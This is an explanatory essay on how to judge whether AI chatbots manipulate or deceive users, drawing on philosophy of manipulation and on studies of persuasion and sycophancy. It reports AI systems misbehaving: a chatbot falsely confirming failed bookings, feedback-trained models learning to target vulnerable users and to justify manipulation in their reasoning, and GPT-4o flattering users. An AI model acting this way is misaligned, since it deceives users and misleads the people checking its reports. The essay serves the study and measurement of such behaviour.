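Suppose a company wants people to spend more time with its companion chatbot. Whenever a user types "goodbye", an algorithm picks one of several replies generated by a language model, records whether the user keeps talking, and gradually favours the reply that works best. Of every 1,000 users who get each reply, 80 stay after a plain goodbye, 110 after an offer to summarise the conversation, and 190 after a message that the chatbot will be lonely without them. Before long, nearly everyone who tries to leave gets the message about loneliness.

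A person who wrote that message to make users feel guilty would be manipulating them. But nobody at the company wrote it or has read it, and the algorithm only compares numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an algorithm of this kind, which tries out content and keeps whatever raises engagement, manipulates its users.

Someone who judges the algorithm by its effects doesn't need to know whether it has intentions. She can measure how much longer users stay and whether they sleep worse. Someone who judges by how people reach their decisions can find out whether users stayed out of guilt. The question is harder for someone who judges by conduct. If manipulation requires intent, as most definitions imply, and the algorithm has none, she can't call the lonely message manipulative, however many people it works on.

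### How much intent manipulation requires

*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) distinguishes two easily confused requirements: a general one that a manipulator be able to form intentions, and a more specific one, like Noggle's (1996), that she intend a particular effect, such as leading someone's beliefs or emotions astray.

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires some kind of intent. She points out that it sounds wrong for someone to apologise for manipulating a friend but add that she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. The intent Baron requires is fairly weak, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough to aim at getting another person to do what one wants while being reckless about how one does it. The manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray, or even be aware of having that aim.

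Kate Manne's example of Joan tests how aware a manipulator has to be. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks give her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but it seems plausible that she is manipulating them. People who think manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that she is, but they would then have trouble explaining why small children often seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

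Joan's case is weaker evidence that manipulation requires no state of mind at all. A second woman who gave the same gifts out of simple generosity wouldn't seem manipulative, even if her relatives felt just as guilty. The difference is presumably that Joan's gifts come from a wish for attention, even if she hasn't admitted it to herself. As far as anyone can tell, the algorithm has no such hidden wish.

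### What to call the algorithm

One option is to drop the requirement of intent and say that the algorithm manipulates people because of how its messages work. This makes an assessor's job easier, but it would also make the generous woman a manipulator. The opposite option is to require intent and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. This keeps the ordinary meaning of the word, but it implies that the same guilt trip stops being manipulation once a company automates it. According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably find both options unappealing.

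A compromise is to say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, as Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose, or that its influence is "manipulation-like", as Sven Nyholm puts it. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they leave open whether an assessor should treat such influence as leniently as an accident or as strictly as a deliberate guilt trip.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, offers an account that does more to guide an assessor. He thinks that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person, meaning whether it helps her to act on good reasons because she recognises them. An honest persuader meets two conditions:

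- If her method had not revealed reasons, she would have chosen a different one.
- The method she chooses does reveal reasons.

Anyone who fails either condition manipulates. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Reasons can be emotional, so a graphic smoking warning can reveal a reason.

The lonely message fails the second condition, since it doesn't help a tired user decide whether to go to bed. The algorithm also fails the first, because it would keep the message whether or not the message revealed any reasons. These two failures seem to identify what is wrong with the algorithm without attributing a secret plan to it.

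But the account may count too much as manipulation. If offering a summary had kept the most users, the algorithm would have selected that instead, with the same indifference to reasons. The offer would then be manipulative, although it is harmless and tells users about something they may want. Klenk accepts a similar conclusion about a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. An assessor might prefer to say that the politician's arguments are fine and that her indifference is a reason to watch what she does next.

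It is also unclear whether something that cannot care about reasons can be negligent about them. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) tries to avoid this difficulty by separating manipulating from being manipulated. If Iago had been an android with no intentions, Othello would have had the same complaint about how he came to distrust his wife. Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can contribute to an injustice without having a mind.

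The idea that someone can be manipulated without a manipulator is attractive because it keeps attention on the user. Klenk's use of injustice is less convincing, because he accepts that low underpasses that keep some citizens from reaching a public beach would manipulate them. The underpasses may well be unjust, but they block people's way without affecting how they think.

The last option is to call an algorithm manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from using manipulative messages. This identifies someone who could have acted differently, but it is an odd way to describe what happens to users. Two companies could send the same lonely message, one after careful checks that failed and the other after no checks. On this view, only the second company's users would have been manipulated, although both groups had the same experience.

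The designer's carelessness is therefore better evidence about blame than about whether a message is manipulative. An assessor can use Klenk's question about reasons to decide whether the message is acceptable, without finding out whether an algorithm can care about anything.

### Defining intent by behaviour

Deception raises the same problem, because most accounts require it to be deliberate. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed definitions in 2023 that refer only to how a system behaves and how it would behave if circumstances changed. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise them roughly as follows:

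- A system *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.
- A system *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome gives it enough reason to behave as it does. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the system would be willing to behave differently.
- A system *deceives* someone about a claim if it intentionally causes her decision, she falsely believes the claim, and the system doesn't believe it.

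A travel chatbot might try to book a flight, get an error message that the user can't see, and tell her that the flight is booked. She then gives it a good rating. If the chatbot behaves as though a good rating were worth 2 points and an accurate report 1 point, these values match those in a small war game that Sahbane and colleagues use, in which a weak player pretends to be strong to avoid an attack.

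| Reply after a failed booking | Only a confirmation earns a good rating | The user gives a good rating whatever it says |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight is booked" | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| "The booking failed" | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The chatbot does better by lying when its rating depends on the reply, but would do better by telling the truth if a good rating were guaranteed. So it intentionally causes the good rating by lying. We can infer that the user falsely believes she has a flight, because she would have given a bad rating if she had seen the error. The chatbot doesn't believe she has one, because it saw the error and confirmed the booking anyway. By this definition, it has deceived her.

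The definition also separates deception from an honest mistake. If the booking tool had wrongly reported success, and the chatbot would have passed on an error message had it received one, then the chatbot would have believed that the flight was booked.

The same test of intent works for the goodbye algorithm. If every user stayed whatever the reply, the lonely message would have no advantage over the others, so by this standard the algorithm intends to keep users talking. It doesn't follow that it intends to make them feel guilty, because it would send a cheerful message if that worked better. This is close to Baron's combination of an aim with recklessness about the means, although calling an algorithm reckless may stretch the meaning of the word.

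As Sahbane and colleagues state it, the definition has a gap because it doesn't require the system to have caused the false belief. If a user already believed, wrongly, that the airline offered free meals, a chatbot that had the correct information and persuaded her to book could count as deceiving her about the meals, even if it never mentioned them. An assessor should therefore also check whether an honest reply would have left her with the same belief.

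This criterion is also harder to apply to a language model than to a game, because "what the system would do if the rating were guaranteed" could mean two things. An assessor could tell the finished model that the user has already submitted a rating, and see whether it admits the error. Or the assessor could train another copy of the model with good ratings for every reply, and see whether it learns to lie. The finished model might still lie in the first test even if the copy in the second never learns to. That result would suggest that training favoured the lie because it earned good ratings, but that the finished model now lies whether or not it can gain a better rating.

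Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to prevent deception in two simple games. One method removed the speaker's influence on the listener during training. This worked in the first game, a war game, but in the second, where the speaker could score only by influencing the listener's bets, the speaker learned nothing useful. The other method checked each new strategy for deception, kept only the honest ones, and found the best honest strategy in both games. The check covered every possible situation, which nobody could do for a chatbot.

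### Manipulation that nobody chose

Training can produce the travel chatbot's lie even if no developer wants it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with models that are now old and small. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had trained to be safe, and repeated these steps:

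1. The model talked with simulated users, played mostly by another copy of Llama.
2. The simulated users gave its replies positive or negative feedback.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the ones users rated highly and fewer like the ones they rated badly.

In the booking conversations, users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

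The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. This scores well because it pleases both groups. With 1,000 users, encouraging everyone would please 20 and displease 980, while giving everyone good advice would lose the approval of the 20. An assessor who tested the model on a few typical users would probably have missed the problem, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

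Attempts to remove the behaviour had mixed results. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all. This new behaviour would not have broken a rule against false confirmations.

Williams and colleagues also had a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it sometimes openly planned to manipulate her for her own good. The reasoning would be evidence of intent if it showed how the model reached its replies, but such text can be inaccurate. The researchers also found that the model consistently wrote some justification for whatever training had rewarded. They therefore drew no firm conclusion about intent.

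The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows that this kind of training can select for manipulation, but it does not show how often this happens with real people.

A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

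OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and released the update anyway. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

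This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It does show how a model can start to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

### The model, the developer and the business

The absence of a plan to flatter users does not excuse everything that happened. The model's replies were sycophantic whatever caused them, so an assessor could reasonably give them a bad conduct score. OpenAI's conduct is a separate matter, and it looks careless, though not malicious. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it neither tested for it before launch nor acted on the testers' doubts. If it had left the update in place after recognising the problem, that would have been worse than careless.

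OpenAI both trained GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, but often a different business deploys the model, and then that business's conduct matters too. If a travel company tells a chatbot never to admit that a booking failed, the resulting lie is mainly the company's fault. But the company might tell the chatbot only to keep customers happy, and the chatbot might then give false confirmations because of how the developer trained the model.

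An assessor could distinguish these cases by testing the model with and without the company's instructions, both before and after the developer trained it on user ratings. Suppose she gives each combination 200 bookings that fail, and counts the false confirmations:

| | Without the company's instructions | With the company's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 4 | 10 |
| After training on ratings | 110 | 120 |

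The instructions alone add 6 false confirmations and the training alone adds 106. Together they add 116, slightly more than the sum. The developer's training is therefore the main cause, and rewriting the instructions would prevent few of them. If the top right figure had been 115 and the bottom left 5, the company's instructions would have been the main cause.

The developer could repeat the training without the ratings to confirm that they were the cause, rather than another change in the training. An assessor should also vary what users reveal about themselves, since a model that lies only to trusting customers might look honest on average. The assessor would need the developer's help with much of this, because outsiders can rarely obtain earlier versions of a model or retrain it.

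These experiments can establish what caused the lies, but an assessor needs dated records of test results, complaints and launch decisions to find out what people knew about them. If the travel company received 50 complaints in March about flights that didn't exist and was still using the same chatbot in June, it could hardly claim that the false confirmations were an accident.

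## Whether persuasive tactics predict changed minds

An assessor can count a travel chatbot's false confirmations in an afternoon without involving any customers, but she needs an experiment on people to find out how many customers would believe them. If models that use more manipulative tactics also change more minds, she could use the count to forecast the experiment's result. Akbulut and colleagues point out this possible use and tested whether the relationship holds. Their results suggest that counting tactics is a poor way to forecast effects. Several other experiments help explain why, although none isolates the tactics well enough to be conclusive.

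### One model with two sets of instructions

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. Their eight cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group, and making users doubt either their own perception or the people and institutions around them. Some participants read one-sided cards. The rest talked with the model, whose prompt gave it a hidden goal and, in one of two versions, instructions to use the cues.

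An AI judge then checked every reply from the public-policy conversations for the cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. So the model sometimes appealed to fear or guilt, or maligned a group, without being told to.

The researchers counted a person as having changed sides if she crossed the midpoint of the 100-point scale towards the position the model or cards argued for. If she already leaned that way, they counted her view as strengthened when she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts, and the last column shows whether results differed significantly between the two prompts.

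| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Prompts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 | No |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 | No |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 | No |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12 | 15 | 15 | No |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 | No |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 | Yes |
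| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 | No |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52 | 60 | 62 | No |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 | Yes |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 | Yes |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 | No |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10 | 10 | 11 | No |

On public policy, more than three times as many replies contained cues, but none of the four outcomes changed detectably. The model had most of its influence without the instruction to manipulate. The hidden goal alone raised the share of people who changed sides by about 14 percentage points over the cards, and the instruction added another 3 or 4 points.

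The lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no difference. Before rounding, the model instructed to manipulate was ahead on all twelve outcomes. The same people contributed to several of these outcomes, so the results are not independent, but their consistent direction still suggests a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in changing sides on policy is about −3 to +10 points. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one, which could matter if millions of people used the system.

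The exceptions in finance and health are difficult to interpret because the researchers, who had validated their judge only on policy, did not count the cues in those conversations. In health, the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The researchers suggest that the cards were unusually convincing there, since they looked like reviews from a focus group, and that safety training may have made the model dull to talk to. Participants rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5 in the health conversations, compared with 4.3 in the policy conversations. The instruction to manipulate raised the health rating to 3.2, so it may have made the model more persuasive simply by making it more engaging.

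Results also differed between countries. People in India were more likely to commit to action on policy and health than people in the UK and US, although fewer of them strengthened their views. An assessor who measured only beliefs would have misjudged how likely people in India were to act, however much she knew about the model's tactics.

### Why guilt appeals went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people changed their minds more often in conversations where a particular cue appeared. People were less likely to change their beliefs and act as the model urged when it appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to change when it maligned a group or made them doubt those around them. The researchers published these corrected results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

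These results do not establish that guilt trips backfire or that maligning works, because the model chose its tactics during the conversation and may have based them on how the conversation was going. For example, a model that has run out of arguments with a stubborn user might try guilt. Guilt appeals would then be more common with stubborn users, even if they made those users slightly more willing to agree.

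Suppose 100 participants are receptive and 100 are stubborn, and a guilt appeal raises each person's chance of changing their mind by 5 percentage points. The model uses this appeal on 20 of the receptive participants and 60 of the stubborn ones.

| | Without guilt | With guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 48 of 80 change (60%) | 13 of 20 change (65%) |
| Stubborn | 8 of 40 change (20%) | 15 of 60 change (25%) |
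| Everyone | 56 of 120 change (47%) | 28 of 80 change (35%) |

Guilt appeals make people more likely to change their minds, whether they are easy or hard to persuade. But most of the appeals went to people who were hard to persuade, so people who heard one changed their minds less often overall, and the correlation between guilt appeals and changed minds is negative.

The topic could mislead in the same way. One of the American policies was to end federal funding for public broadcasters. A model arguing for that would be likely to cast doubt on the news media, and if people were easy to persuade on that topic, casting doubt would seem effective even if it had no effect. The researchers also tested several cues against four outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few of the weaker correlations could be due to chance. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

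### How well AI judges recognise manipulation

Forecasting effects from tactics also requires counting the tactics correctly. Akbulut and colleagues first compared their judge with experts on replies that clearly did or did not contain a cue, and the judge was right 95% of the time. They then tested it on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, many of them borderline, and it matched human raters only 57% of the time.

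People also disagree about the borderline cases, which is part of the problem. Experts labeled a small sample, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge, and −0.05 between the experts and ordinary raters. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that the experts agreed more with the judge than with ordinary raters, but 0.15 is still close to chance, so it gives little reason to trust the judge on hard cases.

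*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a similar difficulty. Two of its authors labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies and reached only moderate agreement, between 0.35 and 0.49 on another scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. An AI classifier's agreement with them was only 0.01 to 0.11. The team dropped the classifier and instead had the chatbot record, before each reply, which tactic it planned to use. An outside assessor would rarely have access to these records.

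An unreliable judge makes any real link between tactics and effects look weaker. For example, if the judge's verdicts correlate at 0.5 with whether a guilt appeal is present, and its errors are random, a true correlation of 0.30 between guilt appeals and changed beliefs would appear as about 0.15. Measurement error could therefore partly explain the weak link between propensity and efficacy. Poor judging is less likely to explain why the two prompts had similar results, because the researchers compared people's responses to each prompt without using the judge.

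When another model played the participant, 64.5% of replies contained cues with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants talk. They were also free to prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was taking part, which may explain some of the gap.

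The conditions still ranked in the same order in simulations as with people, and the ratio between them was fairly similar (about 2.9 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 with people). When the researchers asked the model just to help the simulated user decide, the rate was only 1.9%. A developer could reasonably use simulated users to check whether a new version manipulates more than the last one, but shouldn't treat the percentages as estimates of how often real users will encounter manipulation. The percentages also don't measure whether real users would be persuaded.

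### Hidden aims and room to move

The number of minds a system changes also depends on what people believed before they talked with it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. For example, a harmful chatbot might encourage a lonely user to depend on it, while a benign one would encourage her to seek support from people as well. Participants rated a belief related to the aim from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges.

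On average, beliefs moved 5.8 points in the intended direction when the chatbot had a hidden aim and 1.4 points when it had none. Harmful aims moved beliefs by about 10 points, while benign aims had no detectable effect. Telling the chatbot about the user's personality, values and background made no significant difference to either result.

The researchers attribute this to people having more room to move towards the harmful beliefs. Someone who already rates the statement that friends matter more than chatbots at 85 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 15 points, while someone who rates the opposite claim at 30 can go up by 70. Comparing people with similar starting beliefs could test this explanation. If it is right, the measured effect of the same tactics would vary greatly depending on what the chatbot argued for and who was listening.

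Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict from the conversation how far each person's belief would shift. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at between 0.3 and 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. They also systematically underestimated the size of the shifts. The predictions were still better than guessing, so transcripts do contain useful clues, but these may come from the user's replies rather than the chatbot's tactics. A user who writes "that makes sense, I'll try it" reveals a good deal about her belief, whatever the chatbot did to get that reply.

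Developers of tests for manipulation have rarely checked them against changes in real people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues compare their work with earlier datasets for detecting manipulative language, drawn from sources such as film dialogue, reality television and courtroom transcripts. They say nobody had validated any of these datasets in this way.

### Facts, and how many of them

If guilt and fear don't explain most of the persuasion, the best-supported alternative is that chatbots give people a lot of information. Akbulut and colleagues describe two large studies from 2025 that reached this conclusion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that how much factual material a model's replies contained mattered more than personalisation or the model's size. In *Persuading voters using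 human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues found that chatbots in the US, Canada and Poland persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

Those factual claims were not always true. In the *Science* study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A count of the eight cues could miss these inaccuracies, because the cues cover tactics such as guilt trips and false deadlines, not invented statistics.

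A newer set of experiments compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the main comparisons, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and prompted them to persuade by providing information. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised participants' agreement, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much more AI raised it.

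| Human persuaders | Effect of humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

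In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human speed and length, the estimated difference between its performance and that of the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's earlier lead over them had come from the length and speed of its replies.

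This is good evidence that restricting the AI reduced its influence, because participants were randomly assigned to the restricted version. It is weaker evidence that providing less information caused the reduction. A 51-word reply has less room for facts, but also for emotional appeals, reassurance and answers to the user's objections. The delay could also have reduced the AI's influence by making it seem less fluent or knowledgeable. The coached debaters made more claims with no clear gain in persuasion, which is weak evidence against a simple rule that more facts change more minds.

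The restricted AI also achieved around 70% of the unrestricted version's effect with far fewer words. It wrote roughly 330 words in a typical conversation, while the unrestricted version would have written about 1,900 if its replies were as long as in the first experiment. This suggests that the first few arguments produce most of the effect.

In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so its advantage extends beyond ratings on a scale. But the canvassers had to work in text, and the result doesn't show how they would have compared with AI face to face.

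These findings make it harder to judge an AI system's influence by its conduct. Plentiful information best predicts changed minds, but good teachers and advisers also provide it, and a developer who penalised it would make the system less useful. Guilt trips and false deadlines are much easier to object to, but they seem to be weaker predictors.

Checking whether a system's claims are true may be a more promising way to predict its effect on beliefs. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as effective at debunking them. The accuracy of a system's claims is therefore a useful predictor of how much it can mislead people, at least when it is arguing for something false.

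### Showing people the tactics

Influence that depends on hidden tactics might weaken once people can see them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 Americans. Each asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering users towards risky choices when they asked about managing money. About half saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a tactic. These users could open a reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

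Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the disclosures also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, and were less inclined to act on its advice. Afterwards, they were no less confident in their beliefs than people who had not seen the disclosures.

The interface exposed the chatbot's tactics, but it also told people that the chatbot had a hidden aim and what that aim might be. That is a good reason to discount everything the chatbot said, including its honest arguments, so the result may not show that the tactics themselves mattered. A bank's customers would probably listen differently to an adviser if they knew he was on commission, even if nobody pointed out his flattery. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need one group who saw only the tactics and another who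 saw only the aim.

The experiment also lacked a group who saw warnings about a candid chatbot. If people discounted good advice just as heavily when warnings appeared beside it, the interface would be making them more suspicious, not better at telling good advice from bad. This matters because the real interface would have to rely on a classifier, and classifiers make many mistakes. The size of the effect also may not carry over to other topics, since the experiment used topics chosen because an earlier study had found large shifts on them.

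Even with warnings in front of them, people showed no resistance to the chatbot in 40.5% of their 1,927 messages. They disputed the substance of what it had said in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but this correlation has the same weakness as the ones for guilt and fear, since those who already found the chatbot convincing had less reason to resist.

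### An experiment that would separate tactics from content

To find out whether a guilt appeal changes minds, researchers would have to decide by chance who hears one, while giving everyone the same facts. They could do it like this:

1. For each topic, the researchers prepare a fixed set of accurate facts, which the model has to present in every conversation.
2. Before each reply, the model plans whether to use a guilt appeal, much as the chatbot with the tagged replies planned its tactics.
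3. The first time it plans one, chance decides whether the user gets guilt appeals from then on or neutral sentences of the same length.
4. The researchers compare the two groups' beliefs and choices straight after the conversation and again some weeks later.

Everyone in the comparison would have reached a point where the model was about to use guilt, so stubborn users would be equally common in both groups, apart from chance. The misleading pattern in the earlier example therefore couldn't arise.

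The experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on changing sides, if the true effect were the same 3.5 percentage points as in the policy conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had a little over 500. Detecting a 3-point difference in average movement on the 100-point scale would take fewer people, roughly 850 in each group, if individual changes varied as much as they did among the people who talked with GPT-4o.

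Some tactics are hard to separate from content. Researchers can usually remove a guilt appeal from a message without changing its facts, but a false promise or an exaggerated danger is itself a claim. For those tactics, they could vary whether the claim is true and keep its wording as similar as possible. They could also vary the number of facts, giving some users three and others twelve. If adding nine weak or irrelevant facts persuaded people nearly as well as adding nine good ones, chatbots would be changing minds through the number of facts more than their quality, which is much less like rational persuasion than it first appears.

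Even with a clear result about guilt, a developer wouldn't know whether a model's overall score for tactics predicts its effects. To find out, researchers would have to score perhaps 20 models, measure how far each one moves people's beliefs, and compare the two rankings. With 900 people per model, they could measure each model's average effect to within about 1.5 points. This would take about 18,000 conversations, roughly as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected. The researchers would then have to check whether the scores also predict the effects of models they had left out, because developers most need predictions for new models that nobody has tested on people.

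## Whether good answers lead to good decisions

Experts can mark a chatbot's advice without involving the people who would use it. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers asked GPT-5.5 and two other models patients' questions about breathing problems. Many answers were accurate and safe, and GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models sometimes failed to recognise how urgently a patient needed care. The researchers say their results don't establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised. Higher marks wouldn't have established this either, because a patient's decision depends on more than the answer.

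### From an answer to an outcome

The woman with high blood pressure has to get through several steps, and each can go wrong:

1. She describes her situation. She may leave out the painkillers she takes most days, because she doesn't think of them as medicine.
2. The chatbot replies. It may get a fact wrong, or bury the one that matters among six that don't.
3. She takes something from the reply. She may remember the side effects and forget how rare they are.
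4. She acts. She may agree that the drug would suit her and never collect the prescription.
5. Her decision turns out well or badly. She may choose sensibly and still be one of the few people who react badly to the drug.

Marking the answers tests only the second step, usually on the assumption that the first went perfectly, since the question's author has included whatever they thought relevant. If each of the first four steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66 patients in 100 get through all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An assessor who saw only the answers would report 90% success.

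The reply can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same facts about mental health cases, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Many models answered the clinician much as a colleague would and gave the others simpler, more hedged advice. A test that uses questions in a doctor's words could therefore overestimate the quality of the answers the public gets.

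Simpler advice isn't always worse, though. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. This evidence is tentative because the study had only ten lay readers and five physicians.

### A medical trial with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared what models know with what people manage to do with their help. The trial worked like this:

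1. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right next step for each, from five options that ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.
2. 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. Chance decided whether they had to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or could look for help as they normally would. Most people in this last group, the baseline, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.
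3. Everyone chose a next step and named the conditions they had considered.
4. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

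People in the baseline group chose the right next step about as often as those who used a model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models therefore left people worse at naming conditions than a search engine did, even though the models did this very well themselves when given the full scenario. With 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in the choice of next step, but not the large benefit that the models' own scores might suggest.

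### Where the exchange broke down

GPT-4o named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when it had the full scenario, but only about 66% of the time in conversation with a participant. Fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least 31 more from the conversation to the final answer.

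Part of the first loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One person with the symptoms of gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

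The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which fitted a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign. A doctor would probably have asked the other person how the headache started.

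The number of suggestions helps explain the second loss. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. It would be harsh to blame them, since they needed help telling the likely conditions from the unlikely ones.

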